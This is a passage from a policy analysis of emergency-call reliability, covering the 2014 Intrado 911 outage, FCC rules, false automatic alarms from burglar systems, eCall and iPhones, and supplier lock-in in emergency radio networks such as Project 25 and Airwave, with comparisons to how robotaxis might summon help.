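Local dispatch centres can depend on the same supplier. In 2014 Intrado provided some part of the 911 service for more than 3,000 of the country's roughly 6,000 centres. It routed many of their calls through two hubs, one in Englewood, Colorado, and one in Miami.

The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014) traces the failure to a limit in Intrado's software. The software gave a record number to each call bound for a centre with an older type of telephone line, and its programmers had set a maximum for those numbers. When the Englewood hub reached the maximum at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April, it stopped assigning lines, and calls to those centres did not get through.

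The outage affected 81 centres in seven states and lasted up to six hours. More than 6,600 calls never reached a dispatcher, and over 11 million people lived in the affected areas. As far as the FCC could tell, nobody died as a result.

The Miami hub was working and could have taken the calls at once, but the software didn't classify the fault as serious enough to trigger an automatic switch. Low-level alarms began an hour after the failure, but Intrado's staff didn't understand them and also lost time on an unrelated outage in Oregon. At about 6 a.m. they identified the problem and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost immediately.

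Washington State suffered most. Its old system had used about ten selective routers inside the state, but by 2014 a call from a Seattle resident to a Seattle dispatcher could travel through Colorado. A centre that loses service normally diverts calls to a neighbour, but that mostly failed here because the neighbours depended on the same hub. But Brunswick County in North Carolina transferred its calls to a backup centre and lost none.

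The centres in Washington also had trouble finding out what was happening. They had a contract with the telephone company CenturyLink but no direct relationship with its contractor Intrado, whose software had failed. Officials in three counties reported waiting on hold with CenturyLink for half an hour. San Francisco's dispatchers had similar trouble reaching Waymo in 2025.

One private backup arrangement worked well. TCS, an independent company that helped route emergency calls for the internet provider Comcast, noticed that dispatch centres were looking up far fewer callers than it expected from the number of calls. It alerted Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies diverted Comcast customers' calls to an emergency centre that TCS staffed itself. As a result, some callers got through about three hours before Intrado fixed the main fault.

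TCS found the problem by comparing two counts that should have matched. A shared backup centre for robots would need a similar check, because an assistant who receives no requests can't tell whether no vehicle needs help or the connection has failed. The centre could tell the difference if it also knew how many requests the vehicles had tried to send.

Intrado later added an alarm that sounds when too few calls get through, whatever the cause, and made individual calls switch hubs automatically. It also raised the limit on record numbers at both hubs, so the Miami software presumably had the same flaw and could act as a backup only because it had not yet run out of numbers.

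The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage. CenturyLink, which held most of the contracts with the affected states, agreed to pay $16 million, while Intrado, which wrote the faulty software, agreed to pay $1.4 million. Making the main contractor pay more gives it a strong reason to check its suppliers' work.

### What the FCC changed in 2026

The FCC wrote its reliability rules in 2013, after a violent storm in 2012 cut off 911 for millions of people, in some places for days. The rules mostly covered local telephone equipment and backup power, but by the 2020s many failures were starting elsewhere, often on the long-distance links between the carriers and the 911 networks. In its June 2026 order, the FCC listed outages since early 2025 in Pennsylvania, Mississippi, Louisiana, Alabama, Wyoming and Montana, some of them caused by a single cut cable.

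The order extends the rules to the companies that run the new routing networks, shared location databases and major transport links. They will have to take reasonable measures to keep 911 working, which they can show by certifying that they have separate call routes, reliable power with automatic switching to a distant backup site, and monitoring that detects failures. They may use other methods if the FCC finds them good enough. The FCC also replaced annual certifications with a single one that companies must update after major changes.

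The FCC decided against requiring "five nines", or 99.999 per cent availability, which allows only 5.26 minutes of downtime a year. An outage like Intrado's would use up 68 years of that allowance. Many contracts already specify five nines, but one experienced engineer told the FCC that networks with such contracts had still failed for hours at a time, which suggests that a contractual target is not much use without the engineering to support it.

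The FCC also put off deciding what to do about networks that run identical software throughout, a significant gap because the 2014 outage began with a software fault. Better monitoring and automatic switching should shorten that kind of failure, but neither would help if the backup site failed in the same way.

The order does less on interoperability, which it defines as the ability to exchange calls and data in real time without proprietary interfaces. It requires the companies running the routing networks to report once on their progress. The FCC considered it too early to impose tests. It found that smooth transfers between jurisdictions were still the exception, even though suppliers and public agencies had been working on the new system for two decades.

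It has proposed going further by requiring each company, within three years of any future rule, to transfer voice, video, text and data to facilities in at least two other states, using three different providers' systems. The local 911 authority would choose the partners. A transfer would count as successful only if it preserved the caller's location and other essential data. This would be a real test of interoperability, but passing it would not necessarily mean that a dispatcher's typed notes had arrived too.

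Public safety groups told the FCC that waiting would build today's incompatibilities into new networks, while much of the industry wanted more study or no requirement. Law360's *911 Providers Push FCC For Uniform Next-Gen Framework* reports that emergency organisations want 911 authorities to lead the work, rather than have the federal government impose separate testing mandates. That would suit authorities that know which neighbours they most need to reach, but an authority with little money or expertise might not ask for much.

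The new reliability duties and interoperability reports cannot fall due before February 2028. The order took effect on 10 August 2026, but the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) explains that companies will have 18 months to comply after a further public notice, which the FCC had not issued when it published the guide on 3 August. Dispatch centres are exempt from the federal rules, which cover the companies that deliver emergency calls. Local governments decide how many people should staff the centres.

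### How far the comparison with robots goes

Among failures of autonomous systems, a stalled driverless car blocking an ambulance most resembles a 911 emergency. Someone is in danger, delay matters, and the person who needs help did not choose the company responsible. A universal number for reaching any robot's operator, who would be required to answer, would serve the same purpose as 911.

An autonomous car's request for help with traffic cones is much less like a 911 call. London introduced 999 so that operators could answer emergency calls before routine ones, and most American jurisdictions make it a crime to call 911 for anything but an emergency. A public service that answered every request from every machine would mix emergencies with routine requests again. It could sort requests by urgency, but most would still come from businesses that, unlike a person in a burning house, have time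 to compare suppliers and arrange help in advance.

Dispatch centres can also help each other more easily than robot companies can. A dispatcher can take calls from the next county because the callers speak a language the dispatcher understands and the make of phone hardly matters. Remote assistants at different robot companies would first need training on each other's vehicles.

Dispatchers and remote assistants also have different authority. A dispatcher can advise a caller and send a fire engine, but cannot control what the caller does next. When a remote assistant approves a route, the vehicle may drive it. If city employees did this work, the city would take part in driving decisions and would need to settle its legal responsibility for them before any crash.

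If a remote assistant opens a routine question about an obstacle and sees an injured cyclist on the video, the local dispatch centre should handle the case. The assistant, who may be in another state or country, has to find the right centre among thousands. The dispatcher then needs to know the location, the vehicle's condition and what the assistant has seen. Neighbouring counties still struggle to exchange this kind of record.

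Britain's 999 operators offer one model for that handover. A small shared desk could take urgent cases from any company, find out where the machine is and which service should respond, and connect the assistant to the right dispatcher. Its staff would never tell a machine what to do, so they would not need to know how any maker's software works.

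## What happened when alarms, cars and phones began calling for help automatically?

Burglar alarms, cars and phones have sent automatic requests to the emergency services for years, and most of those requests have been false alarms. Some requests go directly to the public dispatcher, while others go first to a private centre that screens them, much as a robotaxi company's assistants handle a car's requests for help before anyone calls the fire service. Both arrangements have existed long enough to suggest what a city could expect if robots also began calling for help.

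### Burglar alarms

When a sensor trips, the alarm signals a private monitoring centre, and an operator there phones the property. If nobody answers, or whoever answers can't give the right code, the operator asks the police to send someone. Even after this check, 94 to 99 per cent of the alarms American police respond to are false, as Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan report in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (2020). User mistakes and technical faults cause these false alarms. Each call takes about 11 minutes of a dispatcher's time, and then usually occupies two officers for 20 minutes.

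A police visit to a real burglary may benefit the whole neighbourhood, because it can take a burglar off the streets. A visit to a faulty sensor benefits only the owner, but nobody knows which kind of alarm it is until someone checks. A stopped robotaxi poses the same problem, because an automatic alert could look identical whether the car is blocking an ambulance or just waiting behind a delivery van.

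Salt Lake City used to give each alarm owner four free police visits and then charge $100 for every further false alarm. In December 2000 it switched to verified response, which means police come only after a guard, the owner or a camera has confirmed a break-in or attempted break-in. Private guards charge about $35 a visit. Police still respond directly to panic buttons and robbery alarms, which people set off deliberately. The city also began fining owners from the first false alarm, with fines rising from $50 to $400.

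Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001 and 350 in 2016. The first drop was so large and sudden that the new rule must have caused most of it. About 99 per cent of responses were still to false alarms, mostly from panic buttons and other devices that skip the check. Responses to genuine alarms also fell, from 64 to 5. Perhaps guards missed some break-ins, or the police logged the verified ones as burglaries instead of alarms.

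The effect on burglary is much less certain. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of other cities that resembled it before the change, and found 26 per cent fewer burglaries than the mix predicted. They do not claim that the policy caused this, and they could match the cities on only three years of earlier data. Actual burglaries rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002. They were still above the 2000 level in 2006, according to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified response summary*. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on what happened in the comparison cities. More than a quarter of the mix was Stockton, California, which made deep cuts to its police force before it went bankrupt in 2012. But the figures give no clear sign that burglars took advantage of the policy.

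Police also reached the most urgent calls faster, in an average of about five and a half minutes in 2002, down from 12 in 2000. But the average was still more than 11 minutes in 2001, when alarm calls had already fallen by nine-tenths. The police may have needed a year to reorganise, as Blackstone and colleagues suggest, or something else may have changed in 2002.

Other cities adopted the same policy with very different results.

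| City | False alarms reported to police in the year before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 16,343 | 530 |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 9,439 | 803 |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 5,979 |
| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,180 |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,334 |

These are only before-and-after figures, but the reason for Broomfield's small change seems clear. A senior police official there said the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms when they were not busy. Owners had little reason to pay for a guard if the police would still come for free.

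Los Angeles kept sending officers and penalised addresses that had two false alarms in a year. Alarm calls fell by 21 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*, but 96 per cent of the calls officers attended were still false alarms. Although this too is only a before-and-after comparison, it suggests that penalties can make owners somewhat more careful without making an alarm a much better sign of a burglary.

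The method of verification also matters. Some monitoring centres listen to live sound from the building before calling the police. London's Metropolitan Police found that 80 per cent of alarms checked this way were still false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police forces. An operator who hears a bang may reasonably report it, especially if a false report costs the monitoring company nothing.

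Seattle charges false alarm fees to alarm companies, which commonly pass them on to customers, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. Fewer than 4 per cent of about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023 led to an arrest or a crime report. Since 1 October 2024 the police have required supporting evidence such as video or an eyewitness, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*.

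Under verified response, alarm owners pay for someone to check the alarms instead of taxpayers. In Salt Lake City, the average owner went from receiving a subsidy of about $43 a year to paying about $61, by Blackstone and colleagues' rough estimate, while other residents gained about $9 each. New alarm permits also fell by 62 per cent between the five years before the change and the five years after. Robotaxi companies already pay for the first check, because their own assistants see a request before any dispatcher does. The public pays when police or firefighters have to find and move a stranded car.

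### A data link from alarm companies to dispatchers

Alarm companies traditionally report a break-in by phone. Their operator rings an ordinary ten-digit number at the dispatch centre, where staff answer 911 calls first. The operator then reads out the details for a dispatcher to type. If the dispatcher has a question or the owner turns up, someone has to ring again.

The Automated Secure Alarm Protocol, or ASAP, replaces these phone calls with messages that go straight into the dispatcher's software. The dispatcher can send back a question and get the answer on the same screen. The alarm industry's association and the dispatchers' professional body wrote the standard together, according to APCO International's *What Is ASAP?*, and the service launched in 2011.

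The alarm industry's association owns the service, so alarm companies share an interface while keeping their own operators. Each city keeps its own dispatchers and still decides who gets a police car. An industry cooperative for robots could start the same way, with a shared link to dispatchers, long before its members agreed to share staff.

Mission Critical Partners, a consultancy that installs the link, presented it to Hawaii's 911 officials in March 2026. According to its slides, in the Hawaii Department of Accounting and General Services' *Communications, Technical, and Finance Meeting* (2026), the link saves more than two minutes per request and covers areas with more than 63 million people. These figures come from the seller, but a message plausibly arrives faster than a phone call that has to queue behind 911 calls.

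Adoption has nevertheless been slow. When the dispatch centre for Champaign County, Illinois, joined in October 2024, it was only the 148th in the country to do so, according to the City of Champaign's *METCAD 9-1-1 Enhances Efficiency with Implementation of ASAP to PSAP* (2024). After 13 years, about one American centre in 40 had joined. Each centre has to pay for installation and ask its software supplier what the connection will cost. It also has to compare addresses with the alarm companies in advance, so that its software recognises each property. Centres would not need to do this for robots that reported coordinates, but the other obstacles would remain.

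A newer part of the system scores each burglar alarm from 0 to 4.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No need to call the police |
| 1 | An alarm with no further information |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably is, with unknown intent |
| 3 | Sound, video, a witness or other data confirms a threat to property |
| 4 | Sound, video, a witness or other data confirms a threat to life |

Robot companies could use a similar scale. A delivery robot stuck against a kerb would score 0 and never reach a dispatcher, while a car blocking a fire station would arrive near the top of the list. But each company would score its own alerts. If a high score gets help sooner, some companies will exaggerate, so the city would need to compare scores with what its crews find.

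### Cars that dial 112

Since 31 March 2018, the European Union has required new types of car and van to carry an emergency calling system called eCall. If the airbags go off, the car calls 112, the European emergency number, and sends a small packet of data that includes its location. The occupants can also make the call by pressing an SOS button.

In 2024, dispatch centres in 15 countries received 356,746 eCalls, but only 53,682 (15 per cent) were real emergencies, according to *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). None of Malta's 18 calls were false, compared with 98.3 per cent of Portugal's 15,626. Such a wide gap suggests that countries also define false calls differently.

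Many false eCalls in Britain come from people pressing the button. Button presses accounted for more than 85 per cent of eCalls in 2024, and about three-quarters of them were false, compared with only about a third of automatic calls, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). Poor button design and demonstrations at car dealerships were among the causes of false calls, so car makers could prevent many of them without changing the crash sensors.

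Salt Lake City verifies burglaries before sending anyone. EENA warns that verifying crashes first would defeat much of the purpose of eCall, which is most valuable when the people in the car are unconscious and can't confirm anything. If nobody responds from a car whose airbags have just gone off, that is a reason to send an ambulance, whereas an unanswered phone call is only weak evidence of a burglary.

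A calculation with invented error rates shows how much the mix of real and false alerts matters. Suppose a monitoring centre passes on 95 per cent of real alerts and 5 per cent of false ones.

| Out of 10,000 alerts | Real | Real alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Real alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 2 per cent are real, as with burglar alarms | 200 | 190 | 490 | 10 |
| If 15 per cent are real, as with eCall | 1,500 | 1,425 | 425 | 75 |

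The same filter misses more than seven times as many real alerts among the eCalls, and each of those may involve an injured person rather than a theft. Robot companies would need different rules for different alerts. A remote assistant could safely screen a report that a car has stopped, but a report that it has hit someone should go straight to a dispatcher, even if many such reports are wrong.

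It is harder to say how many lives eCall saves. Studies suggested it might reduce road deaths by 4 to 8 per cent, but they were theoretical or relied on simulations. Reed's review for the RAC Foundation, *Spoiler Alert* (2025), found little real-world data to check them against. EENA says eCall has cut response times, particularly on rural roads, but gives no figures. Its claim is plausible, since a car can report a crash on an empty road when nobody else has seen it. Installation has been compulsory for more than eight years, which seems long enough to have measured the effect properly.

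### Private centres beside the public number

Many car makers already ran call centres for directions and breakdowns before eCall became compulsory, and EU law lets these centres take crash calls too. The private operator receives the call and the data first, and contacts the public dispatcher if the emergency is real. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) requires every car to carry the free public system as well. Only one of the two systems may be active at a time, and the owner can choose the public one at any point. The public system must take over if the private one fails.

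American drivers have mostly relied on private services. OnStar, a General Motors subscription service, has its own advisers, who receive the crash data, try to speak to the occupants and contact the local 911 centre. No federal law requires cars to carry a public equivalent, so drivers who stop subscribing may lose the automatic call. The European rule guarantees everyone a basic service but also lets companies sell a better one.

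Private centres reduce the number of calls that reach dispatchers. In a 2021 EENA survey, European dispatch centres reported between 10 and 1,500 calls a year from private centres of all kinds, including alarm companies and counselling lines. Moynihan (2022), in *Emergency Communications from Third-Party Service Providers*, attributes these low numbers to filtering. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, a Czech study of alarms worn by older people, suggests that filtering can involve a lot of work. The 216 people in the study triggered 4,409 alarms, of which only 16.6 per cent needed action from the monitoring centre and more than half were accidental.

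But every extra handover takes time and can go wrong. Private operators usually read the location aloud to the dispatcher, because few dispatch centres have a data link for them. One dispatch centre told EENA about an operator who did not speak the driver's language and transferred the call without finding out whether there was an emergency. Waymo tests its Philippine assistants' English, which should prevent that problem in the United States, but a centre that served robots across Europe would need staff who speak many languages.

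If a private call centre dials 112 about a crash, the network connects it to dispatchers near the call centre, who may be in a different country from the crash. According to EENA's *eCall and open issues 2018 revision* (2018), the call centre has to keep a list of each dispatch centre's boundaries and ordinary phone number, and emergency services may refuse its calls.

Robots could have a public fallback like eCall's, but it would need a limit on automatic calls. If every Waymo car in the San Francisco blackout had called 911 whenever it stopped for two minutes, the 1,593 stops would have produced an average of about 145 calls an hour over the 11 hours, with a much higher rate in the early evening. Dispatchers would have had to sort through them during a power failure, although in nearly every case the car later drove on by itself. One message per company, with a map of its stopped cars,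 would have been much more useful.

The connection can also become obsolete. The original eCall works only on 2G and 3G mobile networks, which operators are closing. In Britain, up to four million cars and vans could lose the service, and the last 2G network is due to close by 2033. EU rules require equipment for newer networks in new types of vehicle from January 2026 and in all new vehicles from January 2027, but they don't help older cars. In the United States, OnStar stopped working in older cars when the analogue phone network closed in 2008. A robotaxi company can replace its fleet's modems at the depot, which is much easier than persuading millions of car owners to replace theirs. But a city that bought its own robots might have no one to replace their modems once the maker had gone out of business.

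If an eCall drops out, the dispatcher often can't call the car back, because mobile networks block many of the numbers that cars use. EENA has worked on this problem since 2019, but callbacks still work inconsistently.

### Skiers and the iPhone

In September 2022 Apple added crash detection to the iPhone 14, which lets the phone call the emergency number without a private centre checking the call first. The phone combines readings from its motion sensors, satellite positioning and microphone. According to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*, it sounds an alarm if the readings suggest a severe crash, then calls and plays a recorded message if the owner does not respond within 20 seconds.

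The ski season began two months later. A skier who falls or stops suddenly at the bottom of a slope can produce sensor readings like those of a car crash, and may not hear the alarm through a thick jacket. The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, which has several large ski resorts, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January (about 17 a day), according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Many owners did not answer when dispatchers called back.

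Small centres were least able to cope. Cook County in Minnesota has only one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after the county's prisoners. An official there estimated that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

Dispatchers filtered the calls themselves. The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Grand County, Colorado, could often tell there was no emergency and called back only if something else suggested trouble. This saved time but was risky, because some of the calls were real emergencies. In Summit County, Utah, dispatchers received up to 25 alerts a day in the busy season and passed the serious ones to the ski patrol, according to KPCW's *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (2022).

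Apple changed its software in late 2022 and sent four employees to spend a day at the dispatch centre in Colorado. MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the changes had reduced false calls, partly because many owners had yet to install them. The Colorado count kept rising through January, but so did the number of skiers and presumably the number of new iPhones, so the monthly totals don't show whether the changes worked.

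Only Apple could have made the updates, however well they worked. The dispatchers who handled the false calls could complain to the company, and a sheriff did so through its website for law enforcement, but they had no contract with Apple and could not charge it for their time. A city would be in the same position if a robot maker sent out an update that made its machines call 911 whenever they tipped over. Seattle, by contrast, bills alarm companies for false alarms. A city could also require a maker to test its calling software with a few dispatch centres before switching it on everywhere. Such a test would probably have exposed the skiing problem if one of the centres had been in the mountains in winter.

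### Messages by satellite

A phone or hand-held satellite device can send a call for help from places with no mobile signal, but the message may reach the ground hundreds of miles from the sender. The usual routing by phone mast doesn't work, and many dispatch centres can't receive text messages.

Private relay centres deal with both problems. When Apple introduced emergency texting by satellite in November 2022, it set up centres whose staff read the messages and phone local dispatchers. Garmin, which makes satellite devices for hikers and sailors, has a similar centre in Texas. According to Moynihan, the staff generally establish who needs help, what has happened and where, either from the device or by asking, then find the right dispatch centre and pass on the details.

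A remote assistant who sees an injured cyclist on a car's video has the same job. Robot companies may therefore find it easier to hire an existing relay centre for such cases than to build their own directory of dispatchers. Moynihan notes that some relay centres already take calls from connected machines and private company networks. Like Britain's 999 operators, their staff would not need to learn how each maker's machines work.

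The dispatcher still has to trust the relay centre. Moynihan recommends that each private centre have its own incoming number, so that dispatchers can see who is calling and record how often the information is wrong. EENA also runs a certification programme, according to its *Third Party Service Providers* page. Some agreements in Europe allow a dispatch centre to block a private centre that repeatedly breaks the rules, but this could cut off someone who really needs help. Fines, or the threat of losing customers to another certified centre, would put pressure on the company without blocking its calls.

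## Can suppliers or regulated companies capture a shared system?

A shared backup service would need a supplier, a technical standard and somebody to oversee both. Any of these could be subject to capture, in which a public system comes to serve its suppliers or the companies it regulates instead of the public.

A supplier can become so hard to replace that the buyer has to accept its price. Companies can shape a standard to suit the products they already sell. A regulator can come to depend on money or information from a company it oversees. Emergency radio has examples of all three, and Motorola is the main supplier in two of the cases below.

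### Stigler's argument

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek out the regulation they get, and that it mostly benefits them. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few companies with a lot to gain organise to win these favours, while voters, who each lose only a little, have no good reason to study the subject. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where railways had more to lose from competition.

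A supplier can have much more at stake in a shared system than any one member of the public. Britain's competition authority estimated that the overcharge on the country's emergency radio network was almost £200 million a year. That is about £3 for each resident of Great Britain, too little to prompt public protests, but the total gives a company a strong reason to defend the arrangement.

### Project 25

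American police and fire departments used to buy radios that worked only on certain frequencies and only with the same maker's equipment. In 1989 APCO, the dispatchers' professional body, started Project 25 with manufacturers so that radios from different makers would work together. Twelve years later, on 11 September 2001, warnings from police helicopters did not reach the fire chiefs at the World Trade Center.

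The standard divides a radio system at eight points and specifies an interface for each. The common air interface covers the signal between two radios or between a radio and a tower. A second interface links networks, so one county's officers can talk to the next county's. The other six connect base stations, dispatchers' consoles, telephones, data networks, attached computers and network management tools.

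In 2001 only Project 25's common air interface was complete, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Homeland Security's billion-dollar bet on better communications* (2010). The link between networks, which neighbouring agencies most needed, was unfinished. The federal government recommended Project 25 equipment anyway, and in its 2003 and 2004 grant guidance it told applicants that all the radios they bought should comply. Between 2004 and 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approved more than $4.3 billion in grants to help emergency services communicate with each other.

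Motorola had about 80 per cent of the American market and was the only maker of some compliant components for certain frequencies. It was often the only bidder for Project 25 systems. So in some places the government was paying agencies to buy equipment that met an open standard but that only one company could supply.

Critics think Motorola helped bring this about. Its federal lobbying budget nearly doubled between 2002 and 2005, to $7.6 million, and its lobbyists met the officials who were deciding what the grants could buy. One long-serving public safety official told the Center for Public Integrity that Motorola's influence got the standards written in its favour. DHS guidance also ranked gateways, which join existing radio systems together, lower than Project 25 systems, even though a gateway cost around $10,000 and a new Project 25 system could cost hundreds of millions.

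Harlin McEwen, a former police chief who led communications work for the International Association of Chiefs of Police, defended Motorola. He said that public safety groups had encouraged every manufacturer to take part, and that Motorola was the one that did while others hesitated. A standard does need somebody to build the first products. Other suppliers also had technical problems. New York State cancelled a contract worth more than $2 billion with a Motorola competitor after the system failed a series of tests, although the competitor disputed the results.

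The lobbying figures show that Motorola tried hard to influence the grants, but not that it wrote the standard to exclude anyone. The grant rules probably helped Motorola more than any wording in the standard could have, because they directed billions of dollars to whichever company had products ready, before the interface that would have made it easier to mix suppliers was finished.

Makers began selling equipment as compliant in about 2000, but for much of the next 13 years no one tested whether different makers' products worked together, according to Route Fifty's *Project 25*. Federal scientists began testing radios in 2004, and in 2006 they told Congress that no available radio met the whole standard. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, advised DHS to stop recommending Project 25 until the standards were complete. DHS replied that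 this would remove the manufacturers' incentive to complete them. Both positions were reasonable, but DHS could have kept the incentive by paying only for equipment that had passed a test.

DHS started a voluntary compliance programme in 2008, in which manufacturers tested their own products in DHS-approved laboratories. By 2013 eight laboratories could test the original version of the common air interface, and six of the eight interfaces had published standards. Route Fifty warned that the standards still left room for interpretation and that manufacturers did not all implement them the same way.

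Makers could also add features of their own. Motorola, for example, has offered radios with its own encryption as well as the standard form. If one police department uses Motorola's encryption and its neighbour uses the standard form, their compliant radios can't decode each other's encrypted calls. The extra feature may be useful, but it also gives the first department a reason to keep buying from Motorola.

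By 2025 the standard had largely achieved its first aim of letting an agency choose handsets from several makers for the same network. Interoperability between networks was still less consistent. Makers sold equipment to link networks, but agencies had to buy and configure it and agree on who could use which channels.

A shared system also depends on agencies working together, which is a separate problem from supplier capture. Georgia spent $11 million of federal money on a network to connect local dispatch centres, but months after installation none of the 81 centres was using it. The Washington, D.C. area, one of the few to get full marks in a federal evaluation, had been building relationships between its agencies since a plane crash in 1982. A common interface for robots would need the same relationship-building, and suppliers have little reason to provide it.

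### Airwave

All 108 police, fire and ambulance services in England, Scotland and Wales use Airwave, a dedicated radio network. According to the competition authority's *Appendices and Glossary*, 70 companies showed interest in the government's first notice in 1995. Three groups formed to bid, but by April 1997 only one, led by BT, was left. It signed a contract in 2000 that was due to end in about 2019.

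The contract's price allowed the supplier to recover the cost of building the network and earn a return by 2019. The contract had no provision for an extension. When it ended, the government could take over the equipment at "fair market value", a phrase the Court of Appeal quotes in *Airwave Solutions Limited & Ors v Competition and Markets Authority & Anor*. The market value of the only network of its kind could include all the profit a monopolist expected to make from it, so buying the network might have saved the government very little.

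The government planned to replace Airwave with the Emergency Services Network, which would use the mobile company EE's ordinary 4G network. Motorola won one of the main contracts for the replacement in 2015 and bought Airwave in 2016, so it owned the old network while helping to build the new one. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared the purchase, partly because it expected Airwave to close soon, according to its *Mobile radio network*.

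Airwave's replacement fell years behind schedule, so Airwave stayed in use. By 2021 it accounted for about 7 per cent of Motorola's worldwide revenue and 21 per cent of its pre-tax profit, according to the CMA's *Mobile radio network services* (2023). The Home Office, which negotiates for the emergency services, had no alternative network and could not check what Airwave cost to run. If talks failed, the price agreed in 2016 would continue, which favoured Motorola. The CMA described the result as a "virtually unconstrained monopoly".

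The UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that Motorola would make £1.27 billion in excess profits from 2020 to 2029. This is less than ten years of overcharges at almost £200 million a year because the estimate gives less weight to profits in later years, as economists usually do when valuing future income.

The CMA also found that Motorola had a financial reason to delay the move to the new network, and could do so because the two networks have to connect while users switch over. This finding does not establish that Motorola deliberately caused delays. Large government technology projects often run late anyway, and the Home Office had chosen an ambitious design.

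A price cap that took effect in August 2023 limited Airwave's revenue for that year to about £248 million, more than 40 per cent below Motorola's forecast, according to Urgent Communications' *CMA releases full decision costing Motorola Solutions more than $1 billion*. Before adjustments for inflation, the cap falls from £220 million in 2024 to £204 million in 2029.

Motorola objected that the Home Office had freely agreed to fixed prices in 2016, and that the CMA had seen those contracts when it approved the purchase. The CMA had found nothing wrong with Airwave's service. Motorola warned that rewriting a signed contract would discourage companies from making long-term investments for the British government. That is fair, and future bidders may well charge more to cover the risk. But a customer isn't bargaining freely if it can't turn off its radios because people's lives depend on them.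 According to the CMA, a specialist tribunal rejected Motorola's challenge in December 2023, and the Court of Appeal ended the case in January 2025 by refusing permission to appeal.

The price cap doesn't fit Stigler's theory well, because the regulator took a large amount of money from a company it regulated. One reason may be that the high prices mainly hurt a government ministry, which is far better organised than millions of taxpayers. The CMA also covers the whole economy, so it depends less on any one industry than a specialist radio regulator might.

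Motorola and the government have continued to fight in court. In March 2024 the Home Secretary extended the Airwave contracts by three years, to the end of 2029, and Motorola brought two claims against the decision, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). The Home Office's *March 2026* (2026), a memorandum on the programme, refers to an agreement on the extension. In a separate case, a tribunal has allowed a claim for £600–650 million over Airwave's prices between 2020 and 2023. The Home Office is paying for this case and is the largest claimant, according to Litigation Finance Insider.

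The next problem is that the price cap and the extended contracts both expire at the end of 2029. The new network should be ready for voice calls by March 2028. In 2023 the CMA estimated that moving everyone across would take at least 27 months, so a move that began in March 2028 would finish in June 2030 at the earliest. The Home Office hopes to finish by the end of 2029 or soon afterwards. If the move runs even a few months past 2029, the Home Office will have to negotiate again with the same monopolist, unless the government extends the cap or passes a law to regulate the market.

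The CMA opened a review of the Airwave charge cap on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. It is considering whether changed circumstances justify altering or ending the cap (Wraight, 2026, *CMA reviews Airwave charge control and asks if it should be varied*).

Leaving Airwave has been expensive. The National Audit Office's *Progress with delivering the Emergency Services Network* (2023) put spending on the replacement at £2 billion by March 2023, when no emergency service had moved to it. The Home Office's *Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme* (2026) compares finishing the new network with keeping Airwave until 2044. It puts the cost from 2025 onwards at £9.35 billion for finishing and £9.47 billion for keeping Airwave, a difference of about 1 per cent, so leaving after a long lock-in may not save any money. The case for switching depends on better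 service, mainly emergency calls from places that have no mobile signal now.

The government has tried to avoid repeating this problem. The Home Office's *Response to the CMA's recommendation to develop and implement a plan* (2025) describes separate contracts for the mobile network, which EE runs, and the services on top, which IBM took on in 2024 after Motorola's contract ended. Both must follow international standards, and preparations for the next competitions will start in 2027. Even so, EE got its 2024 contract without a competition. Dividing the work also creates more connections that can fail. An independent panel warned of risks in integration, testing and the transition, according to a 2026 letter to Parliament from the senior civil servant Gareth Davies.

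### FirstNet

The United States built FirstNet, its national data network for emergency services, differently. In 2012 Congress created the First Responder Network Authority, a public body with emergency workers on its board. The authority then signed a 25-year contract with AT&T, which owns and runs the network. AT&T will pay the authority about $18 billion over the contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from deadly disasters*, an opinion piece in favour of renewal. The money pays for the authority's work and network improvements, so Congress doesn't have to fund them every year.

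FirstNet has avoided the delays of Britain's replacement for Airwave. AT&T completed the initial five-year build, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. In September 2026, the authority's board cleared orders to expand the network with 220 new cell sites (Neenan, 2026, *FirstNet Authority Board Clears Orders for 220 New Cell Sites*). Emergency services can also choose another carrier, which Airwave's users could not do.

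The oversight has been less successful. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the service was not sufficiently available during the 2023 Maui wildfires and that senior officials at the authority had tried to interfere with audits, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization*. Maui's fire chief has since pointed out that his department wasn't using FirstNet devices at the time, which makes the fires weaker evidence against the network. He is now adopting the devices and wants Congress to renew the authority.

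The finding about the audits is more worrying, because it concerns the people who are supposed to hold AT&T to its contract. The authority depends on AT&T's payments and is responsible for only one network, so bad news about AT&T also reflects badly on the authority. The officials may have been protecting themselves rather than the company, but the effect on the public would have been much the same.

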